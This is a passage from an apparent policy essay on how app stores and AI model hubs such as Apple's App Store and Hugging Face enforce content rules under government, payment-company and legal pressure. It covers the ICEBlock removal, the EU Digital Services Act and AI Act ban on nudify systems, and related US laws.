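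Regulators could ask for more than openness as a condition of approval. For example, they could require Hugging Face to keep its own moderation staff and budget and to publish every decision about an Nvidia model. But competition authorities normally look for harm to competition, and the Justice Department's reported questions don't cover content moderation.

### How competition law cuts both ways

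Epic sued Apple after it removed Fortnite. In September 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found that Epic had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist, but ordered Apple to let developers direct customers to other ways of paying. Apple later allowed links to outside websites and charged up to 27 per cent on the resulting purchases. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt and banned any commission on those purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but reopened the question of whether Apple could charge any commission.

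Letting customers pay outside an app store reduces the store's conflict of interest, because the store earns less from the apps it polices. But it also makes the apps harder for the store to supervise. A store that handles payments can refund customers, withhold a dishonest developer's earnings and see when an app's sales suddenly rise. It can't do any of this when customers pay on the developer's own website.

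Apple kept exclusive control over which apps iPhones could install because the appeals court accepted in 2023 that protecting security and privacy was a legitimate reason for it. The senators used this reasoning against Apple in their letter about Grok. If safety justifies Apple's control, every obvious failure weakens that justification. Apple therefore has a legal reason to enforce its rules, as well as a commercial reason to enforce them leniently.

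The European Union went further with the Digital Markets Act. The Act calls a company a gatekeeper if businesses depend on its service to reach customers, a different meaning from Kraakman's. Apple must allow rival app stores and apps from outside its own store. It may not rank its own products more favourably than similar ones from competitors, and it must give developers access to its store on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A safety rule that Apple enforced only against its competitors would be hard to defend under these provisions.

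The Act also makes some exceptions for security:

- **Protecting the device.** Apple may take measures to stop outside apps and stores from endangering the phone's hardware or operating system. The measures must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple must justify them.
- **Protecting the user.** Apple may offer settings that help users protect their security when they install outside software. The same conditions apply, and Apple may not switch these settings on by default.
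- **Public health and security.** The European Commission can exempt a company from a particular obligation on these grounds.

The first two exceptions let Apple scan for malware from any source. The exceptions give Apple little basis for blocking a nudify app, because the app harms neither the phone nor its owner. Other laws may still prohibit the app or its images.

For the same reason, Apple can no longer keep legal pornography apps off iPhones in the European Union. In February 2025 the rival marketplace AltStore PAL began offering iPhone users there Hot Tub, an app for browsing pornographic videos. Apple had checked the app for security, as the law allows, but objected publicly that it would never have accepted it in its own store. A new store may set strict rules too, but a developer rejected by one store needs to find only one other that is less strict.

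More outlets therefore protect developers from an unfair store, but they also make a fair store's rules less effective. The loss is small if nearly everyone keeps using the main store, since a ban there still stops casual users from getting the app. It is larger if a rival attracts many customers by permitting what Apple bans.

Nvidia's purchase would not automatically bring Hugging Face under the Digital Markets Act. The Act presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other conditions, its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the European Union. Hugging Face has 18 million users worldwide. Delangue wants 100 million within a few years, which might bring Hugging Face closer to the threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller service after an investigation.

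### Checking for biased enforcement

An auditor can't tell from a platform's total removals whether it favours anyone, because large and small developers may break the rules at different rates. Matched cases can avoid this problem. Working from tests like those for nudify apps, the auditor pairs a well-known app with an obscure one that has the same fault, reports both on the same day with the same evidence, and records what the platform does and how long it takes.

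Suppose an auditor reports 40 such pairs. The platform treats both apps alike in 24 pairs, removes only the small app in 14, and removes only the large one in two. If size made no difference, the 16 pairs treated unequally should split about evenly. A split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2, in either direction, would happen by chance only about four times in a thousand.

Such a result would show that the platform treated the two groups differently, but it wouldn't prove an improper motive. Large apps usually have more legitimate uses, and an honest moderator might take that into account. The auditor should match apps by purpose as well as by fault, and see whether the difference remains. The same method would work on Hugging Face if Nvidia bought it. An auditor could report variants of Nvidia's models and variants of other companies' models, all of which had lost their safeguards in the same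 way.

Published reasons are useful only if they also cover apps that stayed up. A record of removals would have omitted Grok, because Apple found a violation but never removed the app. Apple could publish each confirmed violation by a large developer after a fixed period, such as 90 days, along with the changes it demanded, the deadlines it set and the tests it ran before approval. The delay would let Apple use a private threat while it could still influence the developer, who would know that the public would eventually see whether Apple had followed through.

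Platforms can also reduce bias before a decision. The people who judge violations should not report to anyone responsible for sales, and an executive who intervenes in a case should have to do so in writing. For complaints about the owner's own products, the platform could send the evidence to an outside reviewer with the developer's name removed. Hiding the name won't work for an app as recognizable as Grok, so in such cases the platform would have to rely on the reviewer's independence.

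## Responding to governments and payment companies

Governments and payment companies can also influence how a platform enforces its rules. A government that wants people to stop using an app could prosecute the developer, but it would have to prove in court that the developer broke a law. If officials instead persuade Apple to remove the app, they can block new installations on ordinary iPhones without a judge's approval. Payment companies have similar power over any store that depends on card payments.

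Officials were pressuring distributors to drop material long before app stores existed. In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission couldn't ban anything, so it sent wholesalers lists of titles it objected to and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what they had done. The main wholesaler for Bantam Books stopped filling orders for the listed titles and returned its unsold copies. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional, even though the wholesalers were in theory free to ignore the lists.

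A wholesaler with thousands of titles had little reason to risk prosecution over a few of them. App stores and model hubs carry millions of items, so they have even less reason to defend any single one.

### What a platform can refuse

The table separates four kinds of demand by what the platform may lawfully do in response. Details vary by country, and the row on informal requests describes American law.

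| Demand | Example | What the platform may do | What it risks by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding order | A court or an agency with the legal power orders a store to remove an app | Appeal, ask for narrower terms, and comply only where the order applies | Fines, prosecution or the loss of its business in that country |
| Formal notice | A record company sends a copyright complaint | Refuse if it thinks the complaint is wrong | A lawsuit, without the protection that prompt removal would have given it |
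| Informal request | An official phones to ask for a removal | Refuse outright | No lawful penalty, but perhaps hostility in its other dealings with the government |
| Commercial threat | A payment processor warns that it may stop serving the store | Refuse, unless its contract obliges it to comply | The service itself |

The case of youtube-dl, a popular program for downloading videos, shows why a platform should read a formal notice closely. In October 2020 the Recording Industry Association of America complained to GitHub that the program broke YouTube's copy protection, and GitHub removed it. After a public outcry, GitHub restored the program, apparently on legal advice that it only used ordinary web technology and did not break any protection. Gorwa and Veale recount that GitHub set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against such complaints. Between June 2021 and September 2023,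 it offered legal help in more than forty cases before removing anything. But a developer who formally contests a copyright complaint has to give a real name, and some would rather lose the project than do so.

Informal requests are harder to assess. American law allows officials to criticise a platform and try to persuade it, but not to threaten it. The platform might also agree with the officials, and most platforms' rules are broad enough to justify removing almost anything.

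### The removal of ICEBlock

ICEBlock let iPhone owners mark on a map where they had seen agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It did not accept photographs or videos. Apple had put it in the App Store by April 2025, and it had about 20,000 users when CNN reported on it on 30 June. By October it had more than a million, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) filed by the developer's lawyers, who include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

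Apple kept the app in its store after officials criticized it on the day of CNN's report. Todd Lyons, the acting director of ICE, said the app invited violence. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said its developer, Joshua Aaron, was under investigation and had better "watch out".

On 24 September a gunman fired at an ICE building in Dallas from a nearby roof, killing two detainees. FBI director Kash Patel linked the attack to someone who had researched apps that track ICE, according to Police1, a news site for police officers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Press Apple, Google Over Apps Used to Track Law Enforcement* (2025) asserts that the gunman used ICEBlock to track agents. Either claim would be a reasonable ground for Apple to review the app again. But the target was an office with a fixed address, which anyone could have found without the app.

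On 2 October, US Attorney General Pam Bondi said, "We reached out to Apple today demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple removed it and similar apps the same day. It told ICEBlock's developer, Joshua Aaron, that the app provided "location information about law enforcement officers" that people could use to harm the officers. AppleInsider's *ICE monitoring app takedowns violated the First Amendment* identifies the rule Apple applied as guideline 1.1.1, which bans defamatory, discriminatory or mean-spirited content. Apple mainly uses that rule against apps that attack people for characteristics such as religion or race.

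Apple had some precedent for its decision. Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, was surprised that the app had lasted so long, because Apple already barred apps in which users report drunk-driving checkpoints, even though such apps are legal as far as Tsai knows. But Apple's own Maps app lets drivers report speed checks, so Apple evidently doesn't object to every app that tells people where the police are.

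The removal of another app, Eyes Up, is much harder to defend. The Dallas shooting gave Apple a reason to reconsider live maps of immigration agents, but Eyes Up collected old videos of agents at work and did not report their locations live. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) represents the app's creator, and its *Rosado et al v. Bondi et al* describes how Apple closely examined and approved the app, then removed it a month later as "mean-spirited".

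Nine months later, in July 2026, Apple explained the decision in a letter to Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee. The letter attributed it to concerns about "agent safety", according to MacRumors' *Apple Explains Why It Removed ICE Tracking Apps Last Year* (2026), which cites CNN. *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety* (Sellers, 2026) adds that these included concerns raised by the Trump administration. The explanation is consistent with Apple making its own judgement after the shooting, but also with Apple obeying Bondi. *Apple Faces Scrutiny for Removing Apps Alerting Users to ICE Operations* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that Raskin has asked for an independent review of the decision.

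ICEBlock had no website or Android version. People who had already installed it could keep using it, but Tsai expected the service to die gradually because they would get no updates and couldn't move it to a new phone.

### Suing the officials

Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025. Apple isn't a defendant, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

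Lawyers call informal government pressure on private companies "jawboning." *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi* (Calvert, 2026) places Aaron's case in the same line as two 2024 Supreme Court rulings. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the Court let the gun-rights group pursue its claim that a New York regulator had threatened insurers to make them drop the group. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit over pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government, rather than the networks' own policies, had caused the removals they complained of.

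The government makes much the same argument against Aaron. It contends that he merely assumes officials' criticism led to the removal and has not ruled out that Apple acted for its own reasons. Aaron's lawyers reply that Bondi publicly announced the demand and then presented the removal as compliance. They add that the threats of prosecution made Aaron abandon an Android version. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Aaron v. Bondi* showed no decision on the government's motion to dismiss by mid-November 2026.

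In a parallel case that moved faster, the creator of Eyes Up and the organiser of a Chicago Facebook group about ICE sued the same officials in February 2026. Calvert's *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that Judge Jorge Alonso concluded in April that Bondi and Kristi Noem, the former homeland security secretary, had probably violated the First Amendment by coercing Apple and Facebook. In May the judge ordered the government to notify both companies in writing of the injunction. FIRE's *VICTORY* reports that the government agreed on 12 November to make the injunction permanent.

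That agreement came more than thirteen months after Apple removed Eyes Up, and it binds only the government. Goldman (2026) points out in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* that the judge couldn't order Apple or Facebook to restore anything, because what they carry is their own editorial choice. Goldman concludes that the government had effectively won already by keeping both services offline for months. Such lawsuits may deter future officials, but they are a poor way to get an app restored.

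### Apple's removals in China

Tsai compares ICEBlock with HKmap Live, which protesters in Hong Kong used in 2019 to track the police. Apple approved the app, Chinese state media attacked it, and Apple removed it within days, saying people had used it to ambush officers. Users could still open its website and put a shortcut to it on their phones.

In mainland China, Apple more often acts on legal demands. Apple removed 1,474 apps worldwide at the demand of governments in 2022, 1,435 of them (97 per cent) at China's demand, according to its App Store transparency report. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads from its Chinese store after the country's internet regulator cited national security. In November 2025 it removed two gay dating apps, Blued and Finka, and named the regulator that had ordered the removal.

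AI chatbots were an early target. Shortly before new Chinese rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, Apple removed more than 100 apps that offered ChatGPT or similar services. It told developers that such services needed a licence from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and that ChatGPT had no permit to operate in China. An independent developer whose app merely passed questions to OpenAI could do nothing about ChatGPT's lack of a permit.

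Apple could enforce this rule with very little work because it only had to check for a permit, not test what a chatbot would answer. A government could use the same method to keep untested AI models out of app stores or to exclude models that will discuss its history, and Apple's staff would do the same work in either case.

These removals applied only to the Chinese store, so the developers kept their customers elsewhere. Apple's annual figure can understate how many apps it removes because of a licensing law, since a store may enforce the law without receiving a demand for each app. On the last day of 2020, Apple removed about 39,000 games from its Chinese store, most of which lacked the required government licence, according to the research firm Qimai.

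### The Xi Jinping voice models

In 2023 Hugging Face disabled two projects that apparently let users make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing whatever they liked. One had Xi's name in its title, and the other referred to Winnie the Pooh, a common way of mocking Xi. Both used a voice-conversion program whose licence prohibited "religious and political activities", and Hugging Face's staff cited that clause as the reason for disabling them.

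The clause was a strange basis for the decision. Gorwa and Veale argue that many countries would regard the songs as legitimate satire. The news site 404 Media found that singing models of Joe Biden had stayed online. A ban on political use would seem to cover those models too, though they may have used software under other licences.

It is still unclear who wanted the models removed. Hugging Face keeps a public record of takedown requests, which listed ten by November 2023. The entry about Xi, dated 22 August, was partly redacted, and the record listed no request for the Winnie the Pooh project. After journalists reported on a draft of Gorwa and Veale's paper, Hugging Face unredacted some of the text and said the request had come from the rights holder. That explanation may be complete, since a developer in China might well object to having their software used to mock Xi, whether or not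 an official had contacted them. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether any government had applied pressure.

GitHub received similar requests in 2021. That January, the Beijing Network Industry Association sent a letter objecting to Xi Jinping voice projects, which it said harmed "national honor and interest" under Chinese law. GitHub published the letter in full. It apparently refused to remove the projects worldwide, since many were still accessible from Europe when Gorwa and Veale checked.

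GitHub's approach left a public record and prevented a Chinese legal claim from restricting what Europeans could download. Hugging Face relied on a licence, treating what may have been a political dispute as a contractual one, and applied the result worldwide.

### Steam, itch.io and the card companies

Payment companies can apply the same kind of pressure without claiming that anyone broke a law. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women, had objected to *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence that its developer withdrew from the game store Steam in April 2025. On 11 July the group published an open letter asking executives at PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies to stop processing payments for Steam, the smaller store itch.io and other sites that sold games featuring rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said it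 turned to them because Valve, Steam's owner, had ignored its complaints for months.

Within days, Valve banned content that might violate the standards of its payment processors, card networks, banks or internet providers, and removed hundreds of adult games. It explained that losing payment methods would prevent customers from buying anything else on Steam. PayPal's bank had stopped processing Steam purchases in several currencies that month.

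On 24 July itch.io announced that it had hidden all its adult material, about 20,000 items, from search and browsing. It also removed some pages completely. The company said it had to act before it could review the items individually. It reportedly also hid *Consume Me*, a prize-winning game about a teenager's disordered eating, and non-pornographic works with gay and transgender themes. A week later, itch.io began to restore free adult items in search. Paid items stayed hidden while it negotiated with payment processors. Stripe said its banking partners did not let it support sexually explicit content.

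Mastercard then denied evaluating any game or requiring any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly, and that Valve's payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. That rule covers material that Mastercard considers "patently offensive" and without serious artistic value. Both accounts can be true, because a card network writes a vague rule, a bank or processor interprets it cautiously, and the store interprets the processor even more cautiously. A developer whose game is removed this way has nobody to appeal to, since each company can say another made the decision.

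Stores give in quickly because refusing could cost them far more than removing a game. A store that sold $1 billion of games a year and kept 30 per cent would earn $25 million a month. A disputed game might earn it $3,000 a year. If refusing to remove the game could cost the store a month of card payments, removal would make financial sense whenever refusing raised the risk of that loss by more than about one in 8,300 (3,000 ÷ 25,000,000). For 500 such games, the threshold would be 6 per cent. A processor therefore doesn't need to make an explicit threat, and the store has almost no financial reason to find out whether the complaint is right.

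### When the pressure is deserved

The campaigners make a serious argument that platforms often ignore harm until someone threatens their business. According to Gorwa and Veale, platforms meaningfully change how they moderate content mainly because of legal, commercial and political pressure. In December 2020 a *New York Times* column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub that some victims had struggled for years to have removed. Mastercard and Visa stopped serving the site within a week. Pornhub then removed every video from unverified uploaders, about 10 million in all. Many were presumably lawful, but the site had no reliable way to tell which ones.

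The senators' letter about Grok is a milder example because they asked Apple and Google only to enforce rules the companies already had. Civitai banned models of real people after payment companies pushed for it. The ban was too broad, but it removed thousands of tools for making fake pornography.

Censors can use the same route because its success depends on how much the platform fears whoever is asking, and hardly at all on whether the complaint is justified. Bondi's demand worked as quickly as the card companies' had, and one of the apps removed was an archive of public officials at work.

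A fair test is whether the item broke a specific published rule before the demand arrived, and whether an outsider could check. The demands over Grok and the Pornhub videos of children clearly pass. The demand over Eyes Up does not, since Apple had approved the app a month earlier. ICEBlock is a closer case because the shooting was new evidence of a risk, but Apple would have a stronger defence if it had a written rule against live maps of police officers and enforced it against speed-check reports too. Rules against "mean-spirited" content, "political activities" and damage to a brand are weak by this test, because a platform can stretch them to fit almost any demand and still say it was enforcing its own policy.

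### Safeguards and what they miss

A platform can require every government request to be in writing and to identify the law that the item breaks. An official who has to sign a legal claim may hesitate to make it, and the developer can contest the claim. If the Justice Department had been unable to name a law, Apple could still have removed ICEBlock but would have had to take responsibility for the decision. The requirement is less useful in a country such as China, where the government can easily cite a law. A payment processor can also satisfy it by citing a brand-protection rule.

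Publishing requests in full, as GitHub does, lets outsiders notice patterns, such as repeated demands to remove satire of one politician. This is better than publishing a yearly total, which gives the number of removals but not the reasons. The published record should include refused requests. It should also cover phone calls as well as letters, because officials will otherwise phone to keep their requests off the record. It should leave out victims' names and links to dangerous files.

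Limiting a removal to one country prevents the strictest government from setting the rules for everybody. In the chatbot case, this worked for users outside China. It would not have helped ICEBlock, whose users were in the country whose government wanted it removed, and it doesn't help against card networks that operate worldwide. It can also make a justified removal ineffective, because if a model could help someone cause a disaster, blocking the download in one country would be close to useless.

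An independent appeal would have helped most with Eyes Up and the games that itch.io hid by mistake, because a reviewer could have compared each item with the written rule. The reviewer should see the outside request and ask whether the platform would have acted without it. But no reviewer can make a bank process payments, so a platform facing commercial threats needs a second processor, or a contract that requires the first one to identify the offending items and allow time to deal with them. Large stores can negotiate these terms more easily than small ones like itch.io.

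### Safety powers that others can borrow

Any new power to remove AI models for safety will also be available to people with other motives. Suppose a law told model hubs to remove anything that "threatens public security". A government could use it against a model that helps build weapons, but also against one that depicts the country's leader singing. A rule that bans image editors from undressing the person in a test photograph is much harder to abuse, because the model that depicts the leader singing would pass that test even if officials disliked it.

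Narrow rules will miss some dangers that nobody anticipated. A hub may also have only hours to act before people copy a dangerous file, which is too little time for a full legal argument. It could block the download immediately after a credible warning, as PyPI does with suspected malware, and lift the block after a few days unless the requester supplies written evidence and a legal basis. The hub would later publish the request, with dangerous details removed. A developer would then lose a few days to a false alarm, whereas Eyes Up lost more than a year.

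A hub's ability to refuse government requests also depends on who owns it. Nvidia needs American export licences to sell its most advanced chips in China. If it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, a polite request from American officials about a particular model will be harder to refuse, even if they don't mention the licences.

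## Putting legal duties on app stores and model hubs

A government that wants an app removed can pass a law that gives the platform a duty, rather than rely on informal requests, and a court can then decide what the duty requires. In both the United States and the European Union, a company that hosts other people's uploads is usually not liable for them, but the two systems differ on what makes it liable.

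### What a host owes before anyone complains

Section 230 protects American online services from liability for users' posts, even after someone complains. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a man received threats after someone posted fake advertisements with his phone number on AOL. He complained to AOL, but an appeals court held that a service was not liable for a defamatory post it knew about.

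A federal judge applied Section 230 to an app store in 2013. The singer Chubby Checker had sued Hewlett-Packard for carrying a crude app that used his name. The judge dismissed his state-law claims but let a trademark claim continue, because Section 230 doesn't protect services from intellectual property claims. It also doesn't protect them from federal criminal charges or from liability for material they helped create.

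Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over something other than publishing. In 2025 a federal judge in California let customers sue Apple and Google over casino-style apps because the claims concerned payments the stores had processed. A hub has a good claim to Section 230 protection if it only stores a model trained by someone else. Its claim is weaker if it runs the model, because its own computers then produce any picture the model generates, and American courts have not clearly settled whether a generated picture counts as another person's information.

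The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal material it stores only while it doesn't know about the material. Once it knows, it must act quickly or lose that protection. Governments may not require it to monitor everything it stores. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information about illegal products and services, so a complaint can concern an app as well as a picture.

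### From notice to appeal

Suppose a woman finds a Space that makes fake nudes from photographs. Under the Digital Services Act, she can send the hub an electronic notice giving the page's address and explaining why it is illegal. The hub must then decide on the notice carefully and impartially, though the Act sets no fixed deadline. If the notice is precise enough for a careful host to recognize the illegality without detailed legal analysis, the hub can no longer claim that it didn't know.

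If the hub removes the Space, it must tell the developer which facts and rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to contest it. The developer has six months to complain free of charge, and the hub may not use software alone to decide the complaint. The woman can use the same procedure if the hub refuses to act. Either can then go to a certified dispute body, whose decisions are not binding, or to court. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a small turnover are exempt from the appeal rules but must still handle notices and give reasons.

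Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks they create and take steps to reduce them. The App Store and Google Play meet this threshold, but the software hubs have stayed below it. Gorwa and Veale report that GitHub declared 11 to 12 million monthly users in the EU in August 2023 and that Hugging Face published no comparable figure. The European Commission can therefore ask Apple how it keeps nudify apps out of its store, whereas a complaint to Hugging Face normally concerns one page.

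### Banning a named app

Legislators can also name a product and forbid stores from carrying it. In April 2024 Congress prohibited app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. A store that violated the ban would owe up to $5,000 for each user who obtained or updated the app as a result. TikTok claimed 170 million American users, so the penalty could in theory have reached $850 billion, several times the annual profit of Apple or Google.

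A store can obey such a ban without testing anything. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025, and Apple and Google removed TikTok the next day, just before the ban took effect. On 20 January, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. TikTok was soon working again for people who already had the app, but Apple and Google did not restore it to their stores until 13 February, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

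Their caution was sensible, because a president's order doesn't repeal a statute, and the government normally has five years to seek a penalty. In letters that became public that July, Bondi even gave up the Justice Department's claims against the companies. Trump kept extending the pause until TikTok's American business moved to a new joint venture in January 2026.

For eleven months, Apple and Google carried an app that a valid law prohibited, relying on the word of the attorney general, who demanded ICEBlock's removal during the same period. The law's enormous penalty was meant to make the stores obey Congress, but once the government stopped enforcing the law, they depended on the attorney general's goodwill to avoid the penalty. A smaller fine that a regulator imposed consistently would have given officials less to bargain with.

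### Removing an item after a complaint

In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek to Apple and Google as illegal content, using the notice procedure of the Digital Services Act. Kamp had concluded that the app sent German users' data to China without the protection that EU law requires. Kamp turned to Apple and Google because DeepSeek had no office in the EU and, when asked in May, had neither complied nor withdrawn its app from German stores.

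Google said it was reviewing the notice, and neither company announced a removal. A notice obliges a store to decide, but the store may disagree. Here it would have had to judge whether Chinese law gave German users enough protection, which is much harder than judging whether an app makes fake nude images of people. South Korea's privacy regulator achieved more by dealing with the developer. DeepSeek suspended new downloads there in February 2025 and resumed them in April after making changes.

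Kamp's complaint also concerned only the app. DeepSeek's open-weight models were on Hugging Face, and someone who runs one on their own computer sends no data to China. Removing the app would have dealt with the privacy problem without restricting the models, so the app store was the right place to act, even though the notice achieved little.

Since 19 May 2026, the American Take It Down Act has required websites and apps that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule applies to AI-generated fakes, and the Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation.

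However, the Act covers images but not the tools that make them. A woman whose face appears in a sample picture on a model's page could probably have the picture removed within two days, but the model that produced it would stay up. She would also first have to find the picture. *Targeted and Ignored*, a policy brief by Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), similarly criticizes EU law for acting only after the harm and leaving victims to find and report it.

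Shultz and colleagues searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They connected 50 members with deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's women. But they found live manipulated images of only eight members. For another 22, they found pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside the member's portrait or biography. A rule requiring images to be removed within 48 hours would not affect those links.

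### Checking every customer

A standing duty to check applies before anyone complains. Several American states have passed laws that require app stores to verify their customers' ages, beginning with Utah in March 2025. The Texas law, which has been through the most litigation, requires Apple and Google to determine each customer's age and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or makes a purchase in one.

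A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, days before it was due to take effect, and compared the law to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, lifted the block on 28 May 2026 while it considered the case. The court thought the state would probably win, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*.

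Texas's app store age checks began on 4 June. Tech Times' *Texas App Store Age Verification Active* (2026) reports that they apply to new Apple accounts but not existing ones, and that developers who don't connect their apps to Apple's age-checking tools risk a $10,000 penalty. *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* (Cobler and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in early July the Court left the law in force during the litigation. *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the result as making Apple and Google the internet's age gate.

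Three appeal judges have since heard arguments. Sellers (2026), in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*, reports that the outcome may depend on how the law defines an app store. The duty will be hard to defend under the First Amendment if the judges see a store as something like a bookshop, but Texas has a stronger case if they see it as a business that arranges contracts with children.

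California's duty is lighter and starts in January 2027. The person who sets up a phone or computer enters the user's age, and the system passes an age range to apps without asking for identification. This protects privacy better than the Texas approach, but a child who sets up a phone unsupervised can enter a false age.

None of these laws requires a store to find out what an app can do. The store checks the customer's age but relies on the developer for the app's age rating, and many of the nudify apps the Tech Transparency Project found had ratings that allowed minors. Even with an age check, a 14-year-old could have downloaded some of them with the consent of a parent who relied on the wrong rating.

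A duty to check works well when the answer is in a written record. The Digital Services Act requires stores to collect contact details from developers who sell to EU consumers. In February 2025 Apple removed apps whose developers had not declared whether they were traders, and the research company Appfigures counted about 135,000 removals within two days. Apple could remove the apps this quickly because its software only had to check whether a field was empty.

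### The European ban on nudify systems

The EU's ban on AI systems that make NCII or child sexual abuse material requires a judgement about the product itself. The ban was added to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and took effect on 2 December 2026. It was not in the Commission's original proposal of November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). EU governments and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026. The final vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

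Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider (whoever develops a system and offers it under their own name) breaks the ban if producing the forbidden material is the system's "intended purpose". A provider also breaks it if the system's design or capabilities make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it.

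The second part lets a developer keep the capability and add safeguards, unlike a test of capability alone. The Regulation's introductory notes suggest training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and monitoring for abuse. The safeguards are adequate if they match the best current practice and demonstrably reduce the risk, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways.

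It is still unclear how good a filter must be. The free filter on Hugging Face is meant only for English, so it would probably not be enough on its own for a Space open to all of Europe. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

The Regulation settles some disputes between app stores and developers. It covers realistic depictions of intimate body parts or sexual activity, so it excludes the bikini pictures that the Tech Transparency Project counted as a breach of Google's rules, unless they reveal more than a bikini normally would. It lists clothes-fitting apps as lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person has explicitly consented. Apple can still reject such apps, as it did in May, but it can't give the EU ban as the reason.

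Ordinary users are mostly outside the ban. The ban on use applies to "deployers", which the AI Act defines to exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, is therefore too broad in writing that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. National criminal law covers cases such as a teenager who digitally undresses a classmate in a photograph at home. An EU directive requires every member state to make it a crime by June 2027 to create such images and share them publicly, if this is likely to cause serious harm.

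### Fines and the first days

The maximum fine under the AI Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A nudify app developer with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000, compared with up to €350 million for a company with a turnover of €5 billion.

 An authority can also order the app off the market, which probably matters more to so small a business.

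National authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the AI Office alone supervises both AI systems built into the largest platforms and those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would supervise Grok on X on both grounds, while a national authority would normally supervise an unknown developer's nudify app.

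On the first day of the ban, the European Commission also asked Google Play, the App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudify apps reach people through their services and what they have done to prevent it, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It used the Digital Services Act because the new ban does not directly require app stores to remove anything.

A day later, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but app stores can't remove websites, so even perfect enforcement by Apple and Google would leave these online.

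### Who answers for a Space

Suppose one person trains an image-editing model and uploads the weights to Hugging Face. Another builds a Space that lets visitors use the model, and Hugging Face runs the Space on its own machines. A visitor uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a nude. The table shows how the EU ban would probably apply to each of them.

| Party | Probable position under the EU ban | What could change it |
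|---|---|---|
| Trainer of the model | Outside the ban, which covers AI systems; weights need other software before anyone can use them | Packaging the model with an interface as a finished tool |
| Builder of the Space | Provider, and in breach if the Space undresses people on request without adequate safeguards | A good filter, or proof that the free Space was not a commercial activity |
| Hugging Face | Host, protected until it knows about the Space | A precise notice, or offering the tool under its own name |
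| Visitor | Outside the ban if the use is personal | Using the Space for business |

The builder has the clearest responsibility. In AI Forensics' tests, a plain request was usually enough to produce the result, so it was reproducible without technical changes. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to prohibited ones. A hobbyist has a better defence in arguing that they didn't supply the system "in the course of a commercial activity", as the Act's product-law terms require. But free supply can also count as commercial, and it is uncertain how this applies to a hobbyist's free Space.

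A more serious gap concerns people who train models, because someone can upload a LoRA made for pornography and leave others to build the tool that uses it. Shultz and colleagues want authorities to apply the ban to the misuse of open-weight models too. Under the Regulation, a developer's duty to correct misuse depends on how it released the system. The Regulation mentions open-source releases, presumably because developers can't update copies on other people's computers.

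The Digital Services Act describes hosting as storing information at a user's request. Hugging Face would argue that it only hosts the Space, but it also supplies the computing power that makes the picture. EU courts have denied protection to services that play an active role that gives them knowledge of the material or control over it. Hugging Face looks fairly neutral when it runs every Space automatically on the same terms, but it would look less neutral if it chose one to promote.

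### The trouble with calling a hub a distributor

The AI Act's "distributor" category seems to fit hubs. It covers companies that make an AI system available in the EU without being its provider or importer. Product law requires distributors to check products before selling them. A toy shop, for example, has to check that a toy carries the required safety mark.

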